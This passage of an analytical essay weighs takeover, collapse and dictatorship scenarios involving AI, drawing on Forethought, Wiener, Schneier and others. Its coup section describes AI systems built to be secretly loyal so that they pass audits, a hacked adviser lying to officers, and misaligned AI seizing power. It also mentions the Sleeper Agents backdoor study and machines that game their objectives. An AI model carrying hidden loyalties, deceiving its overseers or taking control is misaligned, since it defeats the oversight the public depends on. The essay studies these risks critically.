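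She illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI assistants run much of daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over a network. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Criminals break into connected devices to steal identities and to spy, and botnets of these devices flood power grids and communication networks with traffic in increasingly sophisticated attacks.

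Then an AI-guided cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. People who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on what to do. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this story the devices help bring about the collapse, but they don't rule anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues give household devices a similar role in their discussion of terrorism. They write that a hacker could make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, and that the resulting power surges could burn out transformers that take years to replace. They do not cite a case in which anyone has done this.

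Kasirzadeh describes almost the opposite outcome to Kulveit and colleagues, though writers often group them because both describe slow change. In her account society stops working, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* factories and ministries may run better than ever, but without much regard for people. The collapse she describes would probably wreck data centres and chip factories too, leaving survivors in a terrible position but without machines in charge. Evidence that societies are becoming fragile therefore supports her hypothesis without showing that machines are on their way to ruling people.

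Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can become a global one, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. This explains why a collapse might spread everywhere but not why it would be permanent, and the world economy recovered from the pandemic. Her scenario does not establish permanence either, since it ends with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse as a possibility.

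*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea of accumulative risk to ordinary conversations with AI, where influence could build up through repetition and feedback between the user and the system. It argues that such harm gets less attention than a dramatic catastrophe because it is harder to see and to trace to a cause. The paper describes its scenario as an illustration, not evidence that every system develops this way. The same caution applies to the story of 2040, because slow harms may well be easy to miss, but the lack of an obvious crisis is not evidence that one is building up.

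### The happy slave

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that is much wiser than people and acts in their best interests, whereas in the accounts so far the machines, or the institutions that use them, would stop serving people's interests. The AI advises people on what to eat, which job to take, whom to date and how to vote, and its advice is nearly always better than their own judgement. People who ignore it do worse, so they stop ignoring it, and after a while they lose the ability to decide for themselves.

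Krook compares this to a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot act in their own best interests. In his scenario, the AI would in effect become humanity's guardian. People could insist on making their own decisions and get worse results, or submit "as something of a slave".

Krook uses defences of slavery in the American South to show why comfort would not make up for this. The pro-slavery writer George Fitzhugh claimed in 1857 that the enslaved people of the South were the happiest in the world, and the politician James Henry Hammond told the Senate much the same a year later. They argued that food, shelter and contentment made up for the lack of freedom. Krook answers with Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. He concludes that no reward can adequately compensate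 for the loss of autonomy, and that losing it would be an existential catastrophe for humanity.

Douglass's testimony shows that the people the slave owners called happy were miserable. It doesn't settle what to say about someone who really is content. Krook replies that such a person's happiness would not be true happiness, but that comes close to making his conclusion true by definition. Enslaved people also suffered beatings, forced labour and the sale of their children, none of which Krook's AI inflicts. The two cases are alike only in that someone else controls the person's life.

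By Pettit's standard, an AI guardian that nobody could dismiss would dominate people, however good its advice was. Critics could therefore object to its unchecked power even if they accepted that the people in its care were happy.

Two of Krook's premises are also in tension. He says that no benefit can make up for the loss of autonomy, and that it will become illogical for people to make their own decisions when doing so leads to worse outcomes. But anyone who accepts the first claim has a good reason to put up with worse outcomes. The gradual handover he fears therefore requires people to value convenience above autonomy, or not to notice the exchange, or to lose the choice because banks, employers and courts no longer accept unaided human judgement. Krook expects institutions to apply this last kind of pressure. He also thinks recent trends show that people give up liberty for convenience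 too eagerly.

### When delegation stays free

Handing over a decision can be an exercise of autonomy. A woman who pays an accountant to do her taxes has decided to spend her evenings on something else. She remains in charge as long as she can tell whether the work is good, can find another accountant and can afford to switch. If an AI does the same job on the same terms, it's hard to see what she has lost. She may have gained a good deal. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a response to Kulveit and colleagues on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises that possibility in its title.

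Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door. Inventing something opens the door, but people decide separately whether to go through it. They can also turn back, as Klarna did when its AI customer service disappointed customers. The Netherlands, where most people voted on electronic machines, returned to paper and pencil after campaigners showed in 2006 that the machines were insecure.

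Both reversals were fairly easy. Klarna could hire people who already knew how to talk to customers, and almost anyone can count paper ballots. Neither case is much evidence that people could take back control of an air force or a payments system that they have not run by hand for thirty years. The Dutch government also decided for the whole country at once, so no town lost anything by giving up its machines before the others.

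An insurer that brings back human approval while its rivals do not loses customers, even if every insurer in the country would prefer to keep some human judgement. A law can solve this by binding all of them at once, just as limits on working hours stop hauliers from competing by exhausting their drivers. International competition, especially between armies, is harder to deal with because no government can impose the rule on both sides. Where such rules are possible, the "no choice" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe results partly from a political decision not to make them.

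### Resistance and permanence

Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticised gradual scenarios in his August 2026 paper, particularly those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. He objects that these scenarios show society sliding towards disaster with hardly anyone fighting back. The feedback in them always makes matters worse, whereas in real societies harm also provokes strikes, new laws and revolts that can reduce it.

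Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI, and other opponents have held hunger strikes or tried to corrupt the data that AI models learn from. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He can imagine a lasting conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology, and the people it has put out of work. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to diverge, which would make disempowerment less likely to be global.

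He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. People who fear losing control could then act to prevent it. But such expectations can also make losing control more likely, as when a government speeds up development because it believes a rival is about to win.

The history Jedlička cites shows that people resist, but not that they succeed. He says that the effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the looms stayed in use. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but assume that security forces strengthened by AI would keep it in check. If they are right, past revolts are a poor guide, because every earlier government had to worry about whether its soldiers would obey. People would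 then have far more leverage if they revolted while the state still needed them.

Jedlička argues that gradual disempowerment is unlikely to happen smoothly, and he seems right about that. He does not claim it is impossible. He allows that it could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a government that crushed an uprising might permanently set its society's path.

Even an unopposed decline in human control need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone predicting extinction must show why intervention, adaptation and biological survival would all fail, given that people live all over the world in very different conditions. A prediction of permanent disempowerment must similarly explain why no later generation could regain the control an earlier one gave up.

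Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, had proposed a mechanism in March, five months before Jedlička's critique. Sahoo argues that governments respond to visible crises and neglect slow dangers. Each crisis uses up money and experts needed for prevention and makes human deliberation seem too slow, so governments hand more decisions to AI. Human expertise then shrinks from lack of use. Below a certain threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any institution will pay, because AI is already doing the work more cheaply. The systems also keep applying the values people gave them decades earlier, and nobody is left with the skill to correct them. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity reaches the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions.

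A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows where results like these come from. Suppose a ministry has 100 analysts and needs at least 20 to train replacements. If it loses 10% of them each year, it falls below 20 in the sixteenth year. If a reform halves the rate of loss, it falls below 20 in the thirty-second year. The reform delays this outcome without preventing it, but only because the calculation assumes that losses continue every year and that a ministry with 19 analysts can never recover. If the ministry hired enough people to keep 50 analysts, it would never fall below 20.

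Sahoo's simulation is more elaborate than this, but it can't confirm its own assumptions either, and its figures are not forecasts for any real government. The paper makes the claim of permanence specific enough to test, since researchers can measure how fast people lose skills they have stopped using. It also suggests remedies, such as prevention budgets that can't be spent on crises and a rule that people must make certain decisions themselves, even if AI would be quicker. The threshold is the weakest part, because a ministry that has lost its last analysts might still hire some from a university, call back retired ones, or borrow them from a country that kept its own.

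## The view that the masters would be other people

A government or a company could deliberately use machines to gain power over everyone else, whereas in accounts of gradual disempowerment nobody sets out to end human control. The machines would be doing what their owners wanted, so making AI more obedient would not remove the danger and could make it worse.

### Wiener's comparison with slave labour

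In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener feared human masters more than he feared the machines themselves. Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the first edition, he called the book a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings", by which he meant organisations in which orders only pass downward. The revised 1954 edition is less political, but in it he warns about rule by machine owners and compares machines to slaves.

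Wiener gave this warning in response to a review of his earlier book *Cybernetics*. In the review, published in *Le Monde* in December 1948, a Dominican friar named Dubarle imagined a governing machine that would gather data on markets and public opinion and work out the state's best move, much as a chess program does. A state with this machine would be the best-informed player in every game and could offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation.

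Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control by itself. The real danger, he wrote, was that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use it to increase their control over everyone else. Elsewhere in the book, he blamed any danger to society on how people use machines, not on the machines themselves. He also thought people had been safe so far because machines could not account for the wide range of things people might do. That protection is weaker now that developers train AI on vast records of human behaviour, although a revolt is much harder to predict than a sentence.

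In a chapter on automatic factories, Wiener calls the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and says that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its economic conditions. Slave owners and machine owners both pay for purchase and upkeep but not for wages. If a machine sorts parcels for $4 an hour, a person who sorts them equally fast can't charge more than $4, even if they need $8 an hour to cover rent and food.

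In this comparison, the machine is the slave and the worker is its free competitor. In an earlier passage, which appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener even cites as an advantage of "mechanical slaves" that they do not involve the demoralising effects of human cruelty. The comparison therefore explains how people could become poor, but it doesn't show that machines would enslave anyone. Poor people might then have to accept whatever terms the machines' owners offered.

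Wiener expected the new tools to take ten to twenty years to come into full use, and predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". No such slump followed in those decades, because people found other work that machines could not do. His reasoning applies only to jobs a machine can take over, so it would matter much more if machines could do nearly all jobs.

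### Harari's digital dictatorship

Harari spoke at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 24 January 2018, in a session titled *Will the Future Be Human?* (World Economic Forum, 2018). The physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2018), in *Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship*, summarises the talk as a history of control in which data is now replacing machinery, as machinery once replaced land. Lloyd Parry (2018), in *Data doom*, a news agency report from the meeting, quotes Harari as warning that if democracy cannot adapt, people will live "under the rule of digital dictatorship".

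Harari's reason was that computers can now "hack" human beings. Sensors can track blood pressure and brain activity, and algorithms can use the readings to predict what people want and to manipulate their feelings. In this talk he said the people who owned the data would decide the future, whereas in *Homo Deus* people drift into a network that no one in particular commands. At Davos two years later, he ranked technological disruption with nuclear war and ecological collapse as a threat to the species, and again listed digital dictatorships among its possible results (Harari, 2020, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*).

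To control people, a digital dictatorship would need machines that could act on what its sensors found, or people willing to do so. A wristband might show that a man's pulse rises during the president's speech, but he could be angry, moved or climbing stairs. Even if it identified his feelings correctly, a person or machine would still have to arrest him or persuade him to change his mind.

### Watching people and doing without them

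Watching a population used to take a lot of staff. By the end of the 1980s, East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full time in a country of some 16 million, and had well over 100,000 informers. Cameras, phones and connected cars now collect much of the same information as a by-product of ordinary use. Someone still has to look at it, but software can reduce that work too. If a city has 20,000 cameras and one person can watch ten screens, round-the-clock viewing in three shifts takes 6,000 people. If software passes on only one picture in a hundred, 60 people can do it.

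Connected devices matter more in this view than in the takeover scenarios. A doorbell camera would help a police force find out who visited a journalist, but it would be of little use to a superintelligence trying to acquire factories.

But surveillance does not make soldiers obey. The East German state knew a great deal about its opponents, yet when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces let them pass. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, starts from the same premise as Kulveit and colleagues, that rulers depend on people. Soldiers and officials can refuse illegal or cruel orders, but if AI systems and robots replaced them, developers could build those systems to obey one person.

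The 80,000 Hours podcast adds a historical argument in its description of an interview with Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. Industrial countries needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology and stay competitive, which helped democracy flourish. Advanced AI could reverse that. The argument is plausible, but some industrial countries were brutal dictatorships, so needing educated workers was not enough to make governments free.

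### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Forethought describes several ways in which one person or a small group could take over a country, even an established democracy. The simplest uses the chain of command. Suppose an army facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. If the head of state then gives an illegal order, some of the robots may obey it.

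The plot could also begin inside an AI company. The chief executive replaces the staff with AI systems that follow his instructions, and has them build the next generation to be secretly loyal to him. That generation helps build the same loyalty into the one after it. Years later, the army buys a system that passes all its tests but will take the chief executive's side when he asks.

A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could also break into military robots. If the robots shared software, one flaw might give the group access to most of them. A company that owned highly automated factories could build its own force of drones before the government noticed. The plotters would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

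Some ways of seizing power do not require robot soldiers. A president could use AI to find legal loopholes, design propaganda and select opponents to prosecute, while replacing the officials who might object, such as those at the electoral commission. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell every officer that the coup has already succeeded.

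Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. But mature democracies have rarely had them, largely because their soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The new routes to a coup depend on AI far more capable than today's, and most of those that use military force also require armies to have put that AI in charge of weapons. Forethought's scenarios describe how these conditions could combine to make a coup possible, but they aren't evidence that anyone is close to bringing them about.

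There is some experimental evidence that AI systems could be given secret loyalties. In the "Sleeper Agents" experiment, researchers planted the hidden behaviour themselves. That makes it better evidence for this threat, in which a person plants something, than for MIRI's argument. Forethought says that present-day deception of this kind is basic and easy to discover, and that putting a secret loyalty into a leading AI system unnoticed would be very difficult.

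The forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, has reduced the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. Anthropic gave important organisations access to it before a wider release so that they could strengthen their defences. The post calls this a useful precedent, but points out that it also let a few people at a private company decide who could use a strategically important tool. Disruption is only part of a coup, however, because shutting down a ministry's computers does not make its officials take orders from the hackers.

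### Objections to the coup scenarios

Anyone who replaces soldiers with AI has to trust the AI. A commenter in the online discussion *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because few humans would be left to keep them in check. Forethought accepts that this could happen, and that a human coup might succeed only until the AI took over. The objection gives a would-be dictator good reason to hesitate, but it does little to reassure everyone else.

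Rivals might also have AI that is just as good. Forethought agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over if everyone had the same capabilities, but it expects rising costs and faster progress to leave fewer companies in the lead, perhaps with government encouragement. As of April 2025, only three companies had ever topped the rankings on a difficult science test for AI models. Even with so few companies, one can still expose or resist another as long as neither gets far ahead.

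The hardest question is how far an AI soldier should obey orders. If it always obeys, whoever commands it can use it for a coup. If it can refuse, generals have to trust its judgement about what is legal, perhaps during a constitutional crisis. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Davidson suggested that AI systems should follow the law and company rules, and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, instead of simply obeying a chief executive or president. But preventing AI's owners from misusing it may require giving it some of the independence that MIRI fears, and anyone worried about a machine takeover has reason to dislike weapons that may refuse human commands.

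Forethought recommends spreading control of military AI among several officials, buying it from more than one supplier and letting independent auditors look for secret loyalties. It thinks these measures could make the risk very low, but concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of them. A leader could also misuse them, for example by using a supposed search for disloyalty to replace engineers with allies.

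### Software that manages workers

Companies already use software to control people in a much more limited way. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) reviews research on why employers try to control work. One reason is that an employer buys a worker's time but needs effort, and the worker decides how hard to work. The economist Richard Edwards divided the employer's response into direction, evaluation and discipline. A delivery app can do all three by sending a courier to a restaurant, timing the trip and collecting the customer's rating, and closing the account of a courier who scores badly. It can do this for all its couriers in a city, far more than the few dozen people a foreman could manage.

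Employers also need some consent from workers. Qin and Cheon describe the sociologist Michael Burawoy's research in a machine shop, where workers turned their production quotas into a game and enjoyed beating them, even though this made them work harder for the company. Delivery apps that offer a bonus for ten more orders before midnight probably work in much the same way.

Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement on protecting workers in the European Union, has the most detailed recent figures on couriers. French public research institutes and the medical charity Médecins du Monde surveyed more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux and published the results in March 2026. On average, the couriers worked 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. A 2026 study by the Technical University of Dresden found that delivery riders in Germany had an average of nearly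 one traffic accident a year, and about five in their first year of work.

These are bad conditions, but neither figure shows how much of the harm comes from software. Measuring that would require comparing the couriers with similar people working for a human dispatcher. Low pay can also result from having too many couriers for the available orders. Human Rights Watch's own research, in the United States and a dozen other countries, deals more directly with the apps. Some workers said that ratings, bonuses and other algorithmic pressures led them to accept unsafe orders. The interviews show that this pressure exists, but not how many workers feel it.

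Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) cites a broader figure from the EU agency Eurofound, which says more than 40% of platform workers describe invasive surveillance, limited autonomy and game-like features in their work.

### The Platform Work Directive

In 2024 the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, its first law to protect people who find work through apps. The European Commission estimates that the EU has about 43 million of these workers and that about one in five is wrongly classified as self-employed. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, whatever the contract says, unless the platform proves otherwise. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption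 applies only from that date.

Human Rights Watch says the directive also bans firing by algorithm and prohibits platforms from tracking workers off duty, monitoring their private conversations or predicting whether they will join a union. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, workers gain the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions.

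Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. The Commission can take late governments to court, where they may face fines.

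Workers can have protection even where a country has missed the deadline. Spain has presumed platform workers to be employees since 2021, and Belgium since 2023, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) describes a Polish draft that goes further than the directive requires by letting the labour inspectorate reclassify workers. But Europinione quotes a trade-union researcher, Silvia Rainone, who fears that the Czech government could use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to weaken labour law in other industries.

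The directive shows that governments can still restrict management by software, though slowly. It covers platforms that organise work at a customer's request, so it would not normally apply to a warehouse that uses scanners to time its own staff.

### Domination without ownership

Whether these workers are dominated, in Philip Pettit's sense, depends on whether anyone can check the platform's power over them. A courier whose only income comes from one app is vulnerable if the company can close his account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, even if it never does. He may take a dangerous order just to protect his rating. A student who has savings and can work through three other apps is much freer under the same software. Rights to an explanation and a human review reduce domination for both, provided the reviewer can overturn the decision and the courier can afford to wait for the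 outcome.

In either case, the company holds the power. The software makes that power cheaper to exercise over thousands of people, and perhaps harder to argue with, but managers choose the targets and decide what happens to people who miss them.

None of this is legally slavery. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as a condition in which someone exercises the powers of ownership over a person. A platform can't sell a courier or bring him back if he leaves. International law treats forced labour separately, as involuntary work done under threat of a penalty. Losing access to an app is a serious loss, but ordinary employers can also stop offering work. It could well be forced labour if a courier rented his account from someone who kept his passport and threatened to report him to the police, and that person would be the one forcing him.

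A state could come much closer to enslaving people than a delivery company can. If it used the same kind of software to assign everyone a job, track them outside work and block the bank account of anyone who refused, people could not escape by changing employers. The use of such software to manage couriers shows that some of these tools work, but it is weak evidence that such a state is coming, because couriers can still quit, sue and vote.

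### What would make such rule permanent

To last forever, a dictatorship based on machines would have to survive everything that has ended earlier ones. In Portugal in 1974, army officers overthrew the dictatorship they served. In Romania in 1989, the army changed sides during an uprising. Spain's dictatorship ended after Francisco Franco died in 1975, partly because the king he had chosen as his successor supported democracy. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany.

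A fully automated army would remove the danger of mutiny if its systems were really loyal. Forethought thinks a ruler could then replace even his closest allies, and strikes might have no effect because AI could do the strikers' work. He could also leave AI systems to pursue his goals long after his death. These systems would need to be very capable as well as obedient, because they would have to interpret his wishes in situations he had never imagined, without help from anyone who might want to change those wishes.

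A dictator would still have foreign enemies, and he could lose a war to them if his country had rivals close to it in strength. But Forethought suggests that the country leading in AI could become so dominant that whoever seized it could go on to control the rest of the world. A dictator would also depend on human workers for as long as his machines needed people to mine copper, make chips and repair drones.

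The ruler would be most vulnerable before machines had replaced everyone he needed. Soldiers would have to help test the robots meant to take their jobs, and officials would have to sign the contracts for them. They could refuse if they understood in time what they were helping to build. Many might not understand, because a general planning a coup could order the same robots as one who only wanted fewer casualties.

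## The view that the danger is ordinary and the catastrophe speculative

Most of the scenarios so far need AI more capable than today's, or armies and governments that have given it far more power. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks connected devices can kill people without either, because companies build them badly. Other sceptics reject the long-run scenario itself, arguing either that machines have no will of their own or that societies adopt new technology too slowly to lose control of it.

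### Devices that can kill

Schneier set out his argument in *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018). In MIT Technology Review's *For Safety's Sake, We Must Slow Innovation in Internet-Connected Things* (2018), the interviewer suggested that the book's title was alarmist. Schneier answered that the Internet now affects the world physically, so it puts life and property at risk as well as data. Copying a hospital's records invades patients' privacy, but changing a blood type in those records or disabling a car's steering could kill someone.

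According to *Click Here to Kill Everybody, Book Review*, the book's main scenarios are an attack on a power grid, a murder committed by hacking a car, and a hacked bioprinter that keeps producing copies of a lethal virus. Russian hackers have already carried out the first on a small scale, cutting power in parts of Ukraine at least twice. Only the virus could kill everybody, and only if a printer could make it, it spread worldwide, and every attempt to contain it failed.

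Schneier conceded in 2018 that most attacks still involved data and that few had threatened physical harm. There has since been at least one death. In 2025, King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a patient had died during a 2024 ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier, and that a long wait for a test result had contributed to the death.

Schneier expects worse mainly because of what he calls a class break. A burglar who picks one lock still has to pick the next, but a hacker who finds a flaw in an electronic lock's software can open every lock of that model. Other people can then use the same method without understanding it. In *Click Here to Kill Everyone*, an essay that preceded the book, he says that the attacker behind one large botnet released the code, and that within a week a dozen attack tools were using it.

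In the same essay, Schneier describes the world-sized robot as having no central brain, no single goal and nothing resembling consciousness, with different people controlling different parts of it. He therefore sees the danger as coming from criminals, hostile governments and accidents, which doesn't require the robot to have intentions of its own.

Schneier called himself "less worried about AI" in his book, because most of the risks of driverless cars already exist in connected cars with drivers. But in 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. Days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had meant that the risk from AI deserved as much effort as the other two, and he said he should learn not to sign group statements.

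### Why cheap devices stay unpatched

All software contains undiscovered flaws, so its security depends on patches, the corrections that manufacturers issue after someone finds a flaw. In the book's chapter *Patching Is Failing as a Security Paradigm*, Schneier explains why patching works fairly well for phones and badly for cheap devices. Microsoft and Apple earn enough from their software to keep large security teams. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small company sells 50,000 video doorbells and makes $3 on each. Its entire profit of $150,000 would pay for one security engineer for about a year, but the doorbells might stay in use for ten years.

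By the time someone finds a flaw, the team that designed the product has often moved on to another. The chip maker is selling a newer chip, the device maker is adapting its product to that chip, and the brand on the box may belong to a company that only resells the device. Some of the code may be so old that nobody has the source code needed to fix it. Even if a patch exists, the owner often has to find and install it manually, and many devices can't be patched at all. Schneier advised anyone with a vulnerable video recorder to throw it away and buy a new one.

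Expensive products can also be hard to patch. In 2015 Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles over a software flaw and mailed owners a USB stick to plug into the dashboard. But Schneier expected makers of expensive equipment to get better at patching, as Tesla had by sending patches to its cars overnight.

Makers of cheap cameras have less reason to learn. If criminals use a hijacked camera to attack a website, the camera still works and its owner doesn't know the victim, so the buyer won't pay extra for security and the seller won't provide it. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the sale. Schneier compares it to invisible pollution.

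The security writer Daniel Miessler complained that everyone paying attention already knew connected devices would be a disaster, as Schneier (2018) records in *Daniel Miessler on My Writings about IoT Security*. That may be fair criticism of the alarm, but it does not rebut the economic argument that the externality explains why a problem every expert recognises can remain unsolved for decades.

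Schneier proposes standards, binding rules, and liability laws with penalties large enough to hurt a company's earnings. He also wants a new American agency, because the existing ones deal separately with cars, aircraft and medical devices even though similar software runs in all of them. He wants governments to fix flaws instead of keeping them for spying. *Takeaways from Bruce Schneier's New Book* (2018) quotes him explaining that everyone uses the same computers and phones, so a government can't secure its own networks and leave foreign ones open to attack.

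He accepts that liability would slow innovation, and thinks it should, as it does for medicines and aircraft. But strict rules can also delay urgent repairs, such as a fix for a hacked car. By his own account, changing one line of an aircraft's code can cost over a million dollars and take a year, because the manufacturer has to have the product certified again.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Faster patching has its own dangers. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an automatic update to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The update required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it accessed memory it should not have. Because Falcon runs at the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

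TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next* traces the failure to a second flaw, in the tool that checks updates before release. The HIPAA Journal's *CrowdStrike Confirms Root Cause of Falcon Sensor Outage* adds that the update had passed several levels of testing.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, which Nadeau's *Recent CrowdStrike outage* puts at nearly 1% of all Microsoft systems. Hospitals cancelled surgery, airlines grounded planes and some American emergency call centres were out of service for hours, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* gives the best-known estimate of the cost, which covers only the largest American companies. Healthcare accounted for $1.94 billion of the $5.4 billion.

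CrowdStrike's mistake stopped surgery in many countries because so many hospitals used the same product, which strongly supports Schneier's worry about shared software. Nobody attacked anything, and no machine had a goal at odds with its owner's. The outage also counts against sending every patch to everyone at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to one in a hundred of the affected computers, it would have crashed about 85,000 machines and could have stopped there.

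The outage is weak evidence for a permanent catastrophe. More than 97% of the affected systems were working again by 24 July, partly because technicians could restart a computer and delete the faulty file by hand. Recovery would have taken longer if the technicians' own tools had also failed, but a long outage is still far from irreversible.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Schneier predicted in 2018 that Europe would regulate connected products before the United States did. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU, entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Companies used to disclose flaws mostly by choice, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Get Ready*. Since 11 September 2026, the law has required them to report severe security incidents and any flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.

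According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw or a severe incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month.

The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. According to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*, manufacturers will have to meet security requirements from design through to maintenance, and some sensitive products may need an outside assessment. Products that comply will carry the CE mark, which shows that they meet EU rules. The most serious breaches can bring a fine of €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product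 for which its maker can be liable.

These laws come close to what Schneier asked for, but they do little about devices already in people's homes. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out that the reporting duty covers older products. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) says this duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, while the duty to deal with flaws ends with the support period. The maker of an old camera may therefore have to tell regulators that criminals are hijacking it without having to fix it.

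AI has made that gap more serious. An April 2026 article in Schneier's *Essays* (2026), written with the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, says that Claude Mythos Preview can find flaws and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that this favours systems whose makers can test and patch them continuously. Many cheap devices will never receive that testing and patching.

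### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Schneier's argument does not depend on machines becoming intelligent. The dispute about intelligent machines goes back at least to 1960, when Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued about them in the journal *Science*.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that learning machines might develop strategies faster than their programmers could follow. Because people act slowly, a machine might finish its task before they realised that something was wrong. He imagined a machine trained on war games whose scoring did not match what its country wanted. The forum post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* quotes his warning that the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom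 fetches water as ordered until the boy nearly drowns.

Wiener also returned to the subject of slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and completely obedient, but Wiener thought the two did not go together. He wrote that as machines became more intelligent, the rule of machines that Samuel Butler had foreseen would come nearer.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose draughts program had learned to play better than he did, published his reply on 16 September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* quotes its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

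Samuel had good grounds for this. His program could beat him at draughts, yet it had no purpose beyond the game he gave it, so greater ability had not produced a will. But Wiener's argument doesn't require a will, and the broom in his example has none. Samuel also allowed that a machine could have "subsidiary intentions" derived from its instructions, and Wiener expected trouble from these. A machine told to win on points may adopt the aim of sacrificing a city, although no programmer thought of it.

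The most outdated part of Samuel's reply is his claim that programmers specify the rules in advance, since developers now train AI models instead. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) use Samuel's genie comparison against him, arguing that AI agents resemble the genies in stories because they may do what someone asked without doing what the person meant. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of insurance claims might deny them all.

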